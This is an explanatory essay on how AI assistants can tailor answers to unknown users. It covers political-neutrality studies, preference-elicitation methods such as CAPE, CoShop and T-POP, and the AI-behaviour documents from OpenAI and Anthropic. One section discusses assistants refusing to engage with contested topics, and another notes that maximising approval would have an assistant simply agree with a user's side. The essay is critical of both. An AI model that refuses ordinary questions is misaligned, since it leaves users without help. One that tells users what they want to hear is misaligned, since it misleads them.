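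The protective version is also not safer in every respect. Before and after the August launch, Common Sense Media ran the same 201 prompts, all of which child psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Virtually all the replies before the launch contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, compared with only 13% afterwards. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause these differences, but designers still have to test an option they label "safe".

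### Neutral to whom?

A common objection to neutral answers is that no answer is neutral. Plain English is itself a style, and some readers find it condescending. Whether a political answer seems moderate depends on the reader's own politics, and the political middle differs between countries. Fisher and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated.

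Researchers can measure the narrower question of whether people who disagree can accept the same answer. In an earlier user study, Westwood and colleagues asked Americans whether models' replies favoured Democrats or Republicans. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises the study as finding that people preferred the more neutral replies and perceived a leftward slant across various models.

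Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected much more detailed data for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They call a reply neutral if both sides of an issue approve of it equally and no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The second condition is needed because a reply that both sides dislike equally would also meet the first.

The researchers took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit, some worded calmly and some angrily. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other versions: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.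 The last column gives the regret, which is the larger of the two sides' losses in approval compared with the reply each side liked best.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
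| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The balanced reply has the smallest maximum regret by a clear margin. It also does well on expected value. Based on these averages, a reply written for one side would do better only if more than about 78% of the people asking were on that side. The loss from the cautious answer is far smaller here than the invented 0.3 in the payoff table, and it is about the same for both sides.

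Four of the five models' usual replies pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's pleased both sides almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other reply pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The lean also varied by issue, and most of the models' usual replies on school vouchers pleased conservatives more. Two of the models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have successors that may lean differently.

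These averages include some large drops in approval. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced reply instead of one written for their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to people who objected to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

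Approval is also a weak reason for neutrality, because an angrily worded question often reveals which side the user is on. Once the assistant is more than 78% confident of that side, it maximises expected approval by agreeing with the user. Stray and colleagues therefore argue for balance because they think one source that everyone trusts is better than several sources that hostile groups trust separately. They call having some such widely trusted models a public good. Someone who doesn't share that aim could conclude from the same figures that assistants should take the user's side as soon as they know what it is.

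Trust seems to depend on perceived slant. In a 2026 experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, researchers warned Republicans that models may lean left and Democrats that they may lean right. Perceived bias made the models less persuasive, which is a problem for any assistant that has to correct a user's factual mistake, whatever the assistant's real lean.

### Declining to answer

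Declining to discuss a subject is itself a stance, though it may look like the safest form of neutrality. Refusing to discuss whether abortion should be legal suggests that the question is improper or that the user can't handle the answer. Presenting two sides implies that both deserve a hearing, which the voucher participant objected to.

The implication is reasonable for some questions but false for others. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore don't support presenting two sides of a question when the evidence points to one answer.

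Even on questions of values, refusing to answer is different from giving a balanced answer. Stray and colleagues point out that people may not approve of a refusal even when it is free of slant. They didn't test refusals as a separate kind of reply, but participants praised the one-sided replies more often than the models' usual ones for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing. People strongly disliked 4% of balanced replies, compared with 7% of the usual ones and 14% of the one-sided ones. An assistant can withhold its own opinion and still explain what each side thinks and why, and this evidence favours giving that explanation. Developers' written rules on opinions mostly try to make the same distinction.

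### What blandness costs

The generic answer has a weaker case than the balanced one. The generic answer is the zero point of the share-of-oracle scale, so an assistant that always gives it gets none of the benefit of knowing its users. Bose and colleagues got most of that benefit by answering for the average user, without asking any questions, so a designer with a decent population prior loses a lot by using the generic answer.

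A cautious, neutral answer limits how badly an assistant can serve a new user. Some attempts at personalisation score below zero, and a designer with no prior over users' preferences and no reliable way to guess them could do worse than giving everyone the same answer.

An exhaustive answer has a different drawback, which is that it takes everyone longer to read. Experts who get the plain answer may complain, but lay people who have to read past the graded evidence probably won't, since each has lost only a little time and may not know that a shorter answer was possible. A company that judges its defaults mainly by complaints could therefore easily end up with an inoffensive assistant that wastes some of every user's time.

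## The case for asking first

An exhaustive answer is long because the assistant does not know which part the reader needs. People who favour asking first point out that the reader does know, and could usually say so in a few words. Data about other users can show that one in five is a clinician, but more of it won't show whether this user is one.

Supporters of asking first add that one good reply from the user can settle many later choices. A user who says "I'm a physical therapist" helps the assistant choose its vocabulary, evidence and level of reassurance, probably for the next few requests about backs too. In the payoff table, knowing who was asking added 0.2 per answer, and asking the question subtracted 0.1. If the same person makes four more requests about backs, the knowledge adds 1.0 in total, while the question still subtracts only 0.1. This assumes the reply stays relevant, which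 it won't if the therapist next wants a wedding speech.

### What a question is worth

An assistant can put a number on a question *q* before asking it. For each possible reply *r*, it works out which answer would then be best and how much that answer would be worth on average. It weights these values by how likely each reply is, then subtracts the value of the best answer it could give now:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid r] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

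Asking is worthwhile if the result is larger than the burden of the question. The formula again gives 0.2 for "Are you a clinician?"

"How much anatomical detail do you want?" is a less useful question, although it sounds just as good. Suppose that 90% of experts reply "a lot", and so do 30% of lay people, who don't know what that involves. Of 100 askers, 18 experts and 24 lay people then give this reply. Each of them has a 43% chance of being an expert, up from 20%, so a clinical answer would still be wrong more often than right. The assistant does best to give these 42 people the exhaustive answer, worth 0.7. The other 58 get the plain answer, which suits 56 of them. The average is 0.42 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.854, so asking adds only 0.054. If the assistant couldn't write exhaustive answers, asking would add nothing, because the plain answer would be best whatever the user said.

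In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used this calculation to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests detect Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, so the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each risk. Doctors had often assumed the same values for every patient, which led to a recommendation to test all women over 35.

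Their program starts from the values that earlier patients expressed. At each step it finds the best course of action given the information it has, and estimates how much the woman could expect to lose by following it. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, the program stops and recommends that course of action. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information. Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst.

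The researchers had the recorded values of 51 women. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest. With a loose threshold it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and with a strict one 5.9 to 9.0, although the model contained 108 possible outcomes. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose threshold and at most 0.015 with the strict one. Some individual losses were much larger, including one of 0.28 under the loose threshold. The replies also came from stored data, so the test did not measure the effect of women getting tired or misreading questions while using the program.

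### Several questions in a row

The program judged each question on its own, as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed how this can go wrong. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a decision-maker who acts step by step without being able to see the true state of things. In elicitation, the hidden state is the user's preferences θ. The software can either ask a question, which costs *c*(*q*) and changes what it believes, or choose an answer, which ends the process. If *b* is its current belief and *b<sub>r</sub>* its belief after reply *r*, the value of the best plan is

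$$V(b) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \mathbb{E}_b[U(a,\theta)],\; \max_q \Big[ -c(q) + \sum_r P(r \mid q,b)\, V(b_r) \Big] \Big\}$$

(The formula leaves out Boutilier's discounting of later steps.) The *V* on the right-hand side matters because it includes in a question's value the benefit of further questions that its reply makes worth asking.

In Boutilier's example, there are six items in a ring and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but which two is unknown. The software can choose a pair, from which the user gets one item at random, or a seventh item that is always acceptable. An item the user likes is worth 0.95 on average, a disliked one 0.05 and the seventh item 0.75.

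Suppose the software asks whether the user likes item 6. A "yes" leaves two possible pairs. Choosing either one gives an even chance of the right pair, worth 0.95, or a half-right pair, worth 0.5. The average is 0.725, still below the safe item's 0.75. A "no" leaves four possible pairs and even worse odds. No single reply can change the decision, so each question on its own has a value of zero, and software that judges questions one at a time asks nothing and picks the safe item. If the user answers accurately, two or three questions would identify the pair, and that plan is worth about 0.90 after deducting Boutilier's 0.02 per question.

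An assistant that considers only whether the next question will change its answer is therefore biased towards the exhaustive answer. But planning ahead is hard in practice. Boutilier had to approximate the value function, and the resulting program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Which films to ask a newcomer about

Recommender systems have asked new users about their preferences for decades, usually by showing them items to rate. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) compared ways of choosing those items for MovieLens, a film recommendation site.

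Ratings of popular films reveal little about anyone's taste, and ratings of films that divide people should reveal more. Entropy measures how evenly a film's ratings spread over the five possible scores, so a system could use it to find divisive films. But in a pilot, two people each had to look through several hundred high-entropy films to find ten they had seen. A film with just two ratings, a 1 and a 5, also has high entropy, though asking about it would reveal almost nothing.

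The researchers then tried three other methods on new users, who saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. People who declined to take part got the site's old method, which showed one popular film and nine random ones per page. The last column is an average over those who finished.

| How the site chose films | New users | Gave up | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 91 | 10 | 1.9 |
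| Similar to films already rated | 92 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Popularity (log) × entropy | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| Old method | 76 | 16 | 7.0 |

Multiplying a film's popularity by its entropy approximates the information the site can expect from showing it, since popularity approximates the chance that the user can rate it. In simulations with stored ratings, a version of this method gave the most accurate predictions. Choosing films similar to those the user had already rated turned up far more that people had seen, but the extra ratings improved predictions little. Predictions from 57 ratings collected this way were about as accurate as those from eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suspect that this method kept asking Star Trek fans about more Star Trek films.

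Later interviews used decision trees, in which each reply determines the next question. *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees* argues that interviews work particularly well when they adapt this way, and warns that disappointed newcomers may leave quickly.

The same trade-off applies to an assistant's questions, except that a user's inability to answer can reveal more. Asking which school of manual therapy someone follows would divide therapists sharply but baffle patients. Their confusion would still show that they are probably not therapists, while not having seen an obscure film reveals very little about a person.

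### How CAPE chooses its questions

CAPE, short for Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation, applies these ideas to language-model assistants. Bose and colleagues presented it at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

Before any new user arrives, the designers collect complete preference profiles from many people and learn which preferences go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For each of the 15 most relevant attributes in a task, CAPE fits a linear regression that predicts a user's preference from whatever is known about the other 14. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language models that Bose and colleagues tested against it.

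When a new user appears, CAPE starts from the population prior. It can then score each possible question by information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the user's other preferences that the reply should remove:

$$I(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \Big( \mathrm{Var}[v_{c'}] - \mathbb{E}_v\,\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid v_c = v] \Big)$$

In this formula, *c* is the attribute the question is about, *v<sub>c</sub>* is the user's preference on it, and *c′* runs over the attributes that CAPE hasn't asked about. Suppose half of users want a conversational tone, and 10% of them also want formal definitions, compared with 80% of the other half. Then 45% of all users want formal definitions. A yes-or-no preference with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance for definitions starts at 0.2475. After a question about tone, it falls to 0.09 or 0.16, depending on the answer, for an average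 of 0.125. The question about tone therefore scores about 0.12 for reducing uncertainty about definitions, plus any reductions for the other attributes.

CAPE asks the question, uses Bayes' rule to update its predictions for every attribute, and chooses the next question. After five questions, it predicts the user's full profile, including attributes it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the answer.

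In one test task, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE first asks each about conversational tone. One user strongly wants it, so the next question is about humour. The other strongly rejects it, so CAPE asks about formal definitions instead. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

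Unlike value of information, information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty, even one that would leave the answer unchanged. Bose and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, asking about the attribute with the highest uncertainty under CAPE. They chose the rule for each domain using validation data, and used information gain in only one of the four domains.

### What five questions added

The tests covered medical exam questions, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems in each domain and 50 simulated users per problem. The users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the final answer for every method. The table gives each method's share of oracle.

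| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model told to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, trained for general interactivity | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best in every domain, and the two methods that asked questions without using population data did very badly. They had only what the user had told them, and GPT-4.1 had instructions to use neutral defaults for everything else. Most of the gap is therefore due to CAPE's population data. The population average is the fairer comparison, because it uses the same profiles but asks no questions.

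By that comparison, five questions added between 4.2 and 5.8 points, or about one point each, and closed between 16% and 29% of the remaining gap to the oracle. Reinforcement learning also used five questions, but scored below the population average in three of four domains. These gains are much weaker support for asking than the 12-point average lead over reinforcement learning that Bose and colleagues report in their abstract.

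One reason is that preferences are sparse. If a user cares about three of 15 attributes and the assistant asks about five at random, on average one of the five will matter to the user. The assistant will miss all three 26% of the time and find all three only 2% of the time. Users will then answer many questions with "I don't have a strong preference". Bose and colleagues report that on one medical problem, the reinforcement-learning method asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and each user gave that reply to four of its five questions. They don't give the corresponding figure for CAPE, but its questions can't all have been about attributes that mattered to the user either.

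Choosing better questions seems to help only slightly. When CAPE chose questions at random, its score was only about 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best selection rule, though careful selection saved the user about one question in six. Removing the learned correlations lowered the score far more, keeping it near the population average however many questions CAPE asked. How much the assistant infers from each reply matters most, and those inferences also rely on the population data.

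Bose and colleagues use this result to defend looking only one question ahead. They argue that each reply changes the predictions for every attribute, so a greedy choice already captures much of what later questions would reveal. They did not test a planner like Boutilier's, and they say planning might matter more with fewer questions or a weaker model of the population.

The experiment may understate the benefit of asking a good question. CAPE could only ask about attributes from a fixed list, one at a time, so it could not ask the therapist what they do for a living. Asking may also help unusual users more than the average user, because a population default suits them least. But the simulated users had fixed preferences and reported them without error, which makes asking look easier than it is.

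### At sign-up, or when a task needs it

CAPE asks its questions again for each task. A company could instead give every new user a questionnaire, as MovieLens long did. GroupLens' *Onboarding new users in recommender systems* reports that rating the required 15 films usually took more than five minutes, and that some people gave up before reaching the home page.

GroupLens, the research group behind the site, replaced this with a choice among groups of films, each shown as three typical titles and three descriptive tags. Picking "Disney animation" takes less effort than rating *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Bambi* separately. The site then assumes the newcomer shares the typical ratings of experienced users who prefer the same group. The new process took less than half as long, and users found their first recommendations more useful. Predicted ratings became slightly less accurate, because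 a choice of groups doesn't show whether someone rates generously or harshly.

Microsoft's design guidance for AI products recommends even a short set of sign-up questions only when other ways of overcoming cold start have failed, and suggests making the questions optional, since they distract users from what they came to do.

An assistant has a further reason to wait. A film site recommends films to every user, but an assistant can't tell at sign-up whether someone will want help with a tenancy agreement or a sore back, so it can't calculate how useful a question would be. If it asks about diet the first time someone wants a restaurant, and remembers the answer, it gets nearly all the benefit of asking at sign-up without bothering people who never ask about food. Sign-up questions make more sense for facts that affect almost every request, such as which language someone reads most easily.

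Users may also be unable to list their preferences in advance. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that people seldom recall everything relevant upfront, and that an assistant should draw it out during the task. They tested this with simulated users who had one to three hidden preferences. In one case, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant type, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B moved quickly to regions, local dishes and festivals, and found it with its fifth. Asking about dietary restrictions worked better because the question was broad enough to cover preferences the model had no particular reason to suspect.

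Success rates across all the tasks, which included 20 Questions, ranged from 32% to 98%. The models were small and are now well out of date, so the range is better evidence of how much difficulty varies between tasks than of what an assistant can do today.

### Making new employees choose

The best-known field evidence for compulsory questions comes from retirement saving. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under this requirement than under a later system in which employees stayed out unless they signed up. Employees who had to choose reached a pattern of saving three months after being hired that took 30 months to reach under the opt-in system.

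Evidently many people had a preference but hadn't got round to acting on it. Carroll and colleagues conclude from a model of the decision that requiring people to choose works best when they tend to procrastinate and differ widely in what they want. Limited financial knowledge is a reason to use a default instead.

Users differ, and many never open a settings menu, so asking them directly could reveal preferences they would otherwise leave unstated. But much less is at stake than when a new employee answers a single question about decades of saving. Someone with a sore back may have to answer a question just to get one page of advice. The employee also knows roughly what joining a pension plan means, whereas a patient asked about anatomical detail has the kind of limited knowledge that leads Carroll and colleagues to prefer a default.

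### Users who have no answer yet

The case for asking first depends entirely on users knowing what they prefer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that they often don't. A beginner buying hiking boots can give a size and a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where it is safe to walk. Asking this person what lug depth they prefer is useless until somebody explains it.

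Saracay and colleagues divide product features according to what a user needs in order to form a preference:

- **Search features**, such as price, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples, because people know what they like when they see it.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell without one.

The same feature can belong to different categories for different people. In one study, 25 participants imagined buying a sweater and each considered ten features. For each feature, they could answer a question directly or request help, and every participant requested help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. But the study counted any written preference as a success, so some people may have just named something they had seen in the examples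 or explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an assistant helps simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that distinguish it. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask questions, show examples or explain features. Each of these actions makes the shopper aware only of the kind of feature it suits. The assistant then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the attempt succeeds only if that item is the target.

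Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, and 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three domains. GPT-5.2's results show how much of this difficulty comes from preferences that questions can't reveal. It succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

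None of the five models explained technical features without being asked. They showed examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. So some of the failure came from poor conversation, which a developer could fix, and newer models may already do better.

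CoShop probably overstates the problem. It inferred each feature's category from how often a person had bought items with that feature, which produced some odd results. For all 100 book buyers, it classed the author's name as a credence feature, which implies that they needed a technical explanation before they could prefer one novelist to another. It also counted only one exact item as a success, though a real shopper might be just as happy with a similar one.

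The benchmark also gives every shopper a fixed target, so the conversation uncovers hidden preferences that already exist. If people build their preferences as they go, as Saracay and colleagues maintain, there may be no correct item at the start and no oracle to measure an answer against. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, relaxes the assumption of a fixed target a little. Some of its simulated users want things the shop doesn't stock and have to settle for something else. Others have preferences they would be unlikely to think of unprompted.

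The objection counts more against asking abstract questions than against consulting the user. If the assistant shows a patient two short versions of the same advice, one with more anatomy, the patient can probably tell which they would rather keep reading.

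## The case for answering on a stated assumption and adjusting

An assistant can find out which version of an answer a patient prefers without writing both. It can write the likelier one, say what it assumed about the patient, and change the answer if the patient objects. Most people then get a suitable answer at once, as they would from a population default, and the rest learn how to get a better one.

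### Two replies to the back-pain question

When someone asks for the best way to treat lower back pain, an assistant that asks first might reply "Is this for your own back, or do you treat patients?" and stop there. An assistant that answers on a stated assumption might write:

> Most lower back pain eases within a few weeks. It helps to keep moving as much as you can, and a heat pack may help with the pain. You need urgent medical help if you have numbness around the groin, weakness in your legs or new trouble controlling your bladder or bowels. I've assumed you have a sore back and no medical training. If you treat patients, I can give you a clinical version with the evidence.

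Asking whether the user is a patient or a therapist makes everyone reply before they get any advice, while a short answer that assumes the user is a patient requires a reply only from the therapist. The therapist types the same few words, "I treat patients", whether answering the question or correcting the assumption. With the short answer, a patient who closes the window after the first message has already received the warning signs.

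The last two sentences of the answer state the assumption in terms the reader can check, "no medical training" instead of "low anatomical detail". They also mention an alternative the reader may not have known about. They leave out the assistant's other assumptions, such as that the reader is an adult and wants a short answer, because a full list would be longer than the advice. An assumption is worth mentioning if it could easily be wrong and correcting it would change the answer a lot.

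The payoff table had no row for this policy, which needs two more numbers. Let *p* be the share of askers whom the first answer suits, *s* the share of the others who object, and *d* the loss to someone who has to read a wrong answer and object to it. The average payoff is

$$p + (1-p)\,s\,(1-d)$$

Suppose *d* is 0.2, so a therapist who objects gets 0.8 and one who says nothing gets 0. Asking first still yields 0.9, whatever the mix of askers.

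| Therapists who object | Average if 80% of askers are lay | Average if 50% are lay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Three quarters | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.96 | 0.90 |

If 80% of askers are lay people, answering on a stated assumption does better than asking if more than five in eight therapists object. If askers are evenly split between lay people and therapists, it matches asking only if every therapist objects, and otherwise does worse. Therapists will presumably object less often if they don't know that a clinical version is available. If leaving out the answer's last two sentences cut the share who object from three quarters to a quarter, the average would fall from 0.92 to 0.84.

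### Why a draft is easier to react to

It is easier for a patient to notice whether they are struggling with a draft answer than to imagine answers with different amounts of anatomical detail and say how much they want. In Saracay and colleagues' work, sweater shoppers often needed to see examples before they could state a preference, and a draft gives the patient an example to react to.

A draft also tests many preferences at once. Five questions can miss everything that matters to the user, but a draft includes a choice about every attribute, and the user can object to any of them. Suppose the assistant's first guess is right 70% of the time on each attribute, independently. A user who cares about three attributes will find 0.9 of them wrong on average, and about a third of such users will find nothing wrong. Most often, the user will have one thing to correct.

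People notice what is in a draft more easily than what is missing from it, though. A patient can tell that an answer has too many Latin names, but may not realise that it could have included a week's exercise plan. The assistant still has to offer some additions unprompted.

### OpenAI's rules on guessing and asking

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to assume by default that users have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". The assistant should typically attempt a request and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task was too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with the information available. Before asking a question, it should look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it still needed to ask, it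 should start the work at the same time when feasible. OpenAI thought that, instead of asking trivial questions, the assistant might do better to make assumptions the user could correct.

In OpenAI's examples, an assistant asked about popular colleges in Rochester should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should find out which of three sports teams they mean or cover all three. It may guess the San Francisco Giants only if it remembers that the user is a fan. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it fits the payoff calculation if users are much more likely to mean Rochester, New York, than another Rochester, while the three teams are closer to equally likely.

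A stated assumption can stand in for a preference much better than for a fact that only the user knows. That difference matters in a third example, which seems to contradict the argument for drafts. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask about the tone and any special memories, and considers a generic card a mistake. The user could react to a draft that was too sentimental, but a good card also needs facts about the husband that the assistant can't guess.

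Sometimes nobody is available to answer a question because another program will use the output directly. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with only code in the reply. The assistant assumes the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript, and says so in a code comment.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI added a subsection called "Consider context carefully" to its Model Spec in the edition of 29 October 2026. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its rule that the model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using what it knows about someone against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and treat a one-off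 request as a lasting preference only if the user says it is one.

When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

The model can apparently leave other assumptions unstated. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the new edition's advice as working context in silently or naturally when possible. OpenAI therefore leaves the model to judge whether a guess like "no medical training" is uncertain enough to mention. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they help little in difficult cases.

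Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that supports stating the assumption, in which OpenAI says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant that gives a therapist the plain answer without stating its assumption comes close to doing this. Some differences between the two editions may predate October 2026, because OpenAI also revised the Spec in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

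In its 2025 style guidance, since retired, OpenAI wanted the assistant to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend when talking to strangers, until their subject or tone suggested otherwise. The assistant was supposed to answer a plain "Hello" courteously, but it could answer "yooooooooo" with "Yo!" Newsroom America reports that style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer.

Models still have defaults. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that this model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit instructions such as "be concise". The default length can evidently change from one model to the next, and with fewer written style rules, outsiders have less to compare it with. Corrections can also go out of date, since someone who told an earlier model to be brief may now get answers that are too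 short.

OpenAI kept a stricter default for objectivity. According to Newsroom America, users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. The assistant can therefore guess from a first message that someone is a patient, but it should not treat an angry question about school vouchers as a request for a partisan answer. These rules are goals, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow them.

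### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update, if anything, widened the difference.

The constitution gives Claude default behaviours that operators and users can adjust. One is that Claude is reticent about its own opinions on contested political questions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic thus holds that the model should not simply guess what the user wants to hear about politics.

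The constitution also describes an exercise in which Claude imagines everyone who might have sent a message and chooses the best way to respond to all of them. Suppose a thousand people send the back-pain question. Most have sore backs, some look after a parent who does, and some are clinicians. If Claude has to send them all the same reply, plain advice with the warning signs and a sentence for clinicians is a good candidate. The exercise therefore favors a stated assumption, at least when one group is much larger than the others. But Claude has to judge how large each group is, and the best reply depends heavily on that judgment.

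### Learning from the user's choices

When a user says "I treat patients," the assistant knows exactly what to change. Other users may know only that they like one answer better than another. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assistant might learn from such choices alone. The system writes two answers to each request, and the user picks one. The method is a dueling bandit, which learns from comparisons while still trying alternatives.

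The language model itself doesn't change. A small neural network learns a reward *r* for each text, which estimates how well the text suits this user. It assumes that the user prefers answer *y*<sub>1</sub> to answer *y*<sub>2</sub> with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

For example, if the first answer's reward is 1 point higher, the user should pick it 73% of the time. After every choice, the system refits the network to all the choices so far.

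Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each candidate token *v*, Qu and colleagues add the new network's reward to the language model's own probability:

$$\text{score}(v) = \pi(v \mid y) + \omega\, r([y, v])$$

Here *y* is the text so far, π is the language model's probability and ω sets the strength of the personalisation. The first answer always takes the token with the highest score, so it follows the system's current best guess at what the user wants. The second explores by adding a bonus for tokens whose reward relative to the first answer's is most uncertain.

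Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and now dated. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted one of four styles: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. A separate reward model scored how well the answers matched the style, and GPT-4o judged how often each method's answers matched it better than the unmodified model's did. The table gives averages over the three models.

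| Method | Reward-model score | Wins against unmodified model | Wins, concise style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.35 | – | – |
| Prompt asking for the style | 0.37 | 89% | 88% |
| AMULET, an earlier method | 0.45 | 89% | 85% |
| T-POP | 0.52 | 94% | 88% |

T-POP's average score was 14.7% higher than AMULET's. It scored 28.0% higher on Qwen2-7B and 19.9% higher on Mistral-7B, but the two were nearly equal on Llama-3.1-8B. In tests of concise style, T-POP's scores rose fastest over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60.

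Twenty choices means reading 40 answers, which is a lot to ask of a new user. The prompt needed no choices, and GPT-4o judged it nearly as good overall and equally good for concise answers, though the reward model rated it much lower. Still, a user who can say "shorter" should probably do so. T-POP's approach makes more sense for people who can't describe what they like.

It is also unclear how much T-POP learned from the choices. When Qu and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of them, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. But when they reversed half, leaving almost nothing to learn from, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained network. With 90% reversed, the system should have learned the opposite of what the user wanted, yet it scored 0.493. Much of the improvement in this test therefore seems to have come from something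 other than the user's preferences.

### Users who say nothing

GPT-4o always picked an answer, but real users often won't. A therapist who gets the plain answer may conclude that the assistant can't do better and open a textbook instead. The assistant then learns nothing, or mistakes the silence for approval and learns the wrong thing.

People who won't correct an answer may not reply to a question either, and if the assistant asks first, those who don't reply get no answer. If one asker in five gives up instead of replying, asking first averages 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is lower than the 0.8 that the plain answer averages when no therapist objects. A designer can also make objecting easier by adding a button for the clinical version, so the therapist doesn't have to type.

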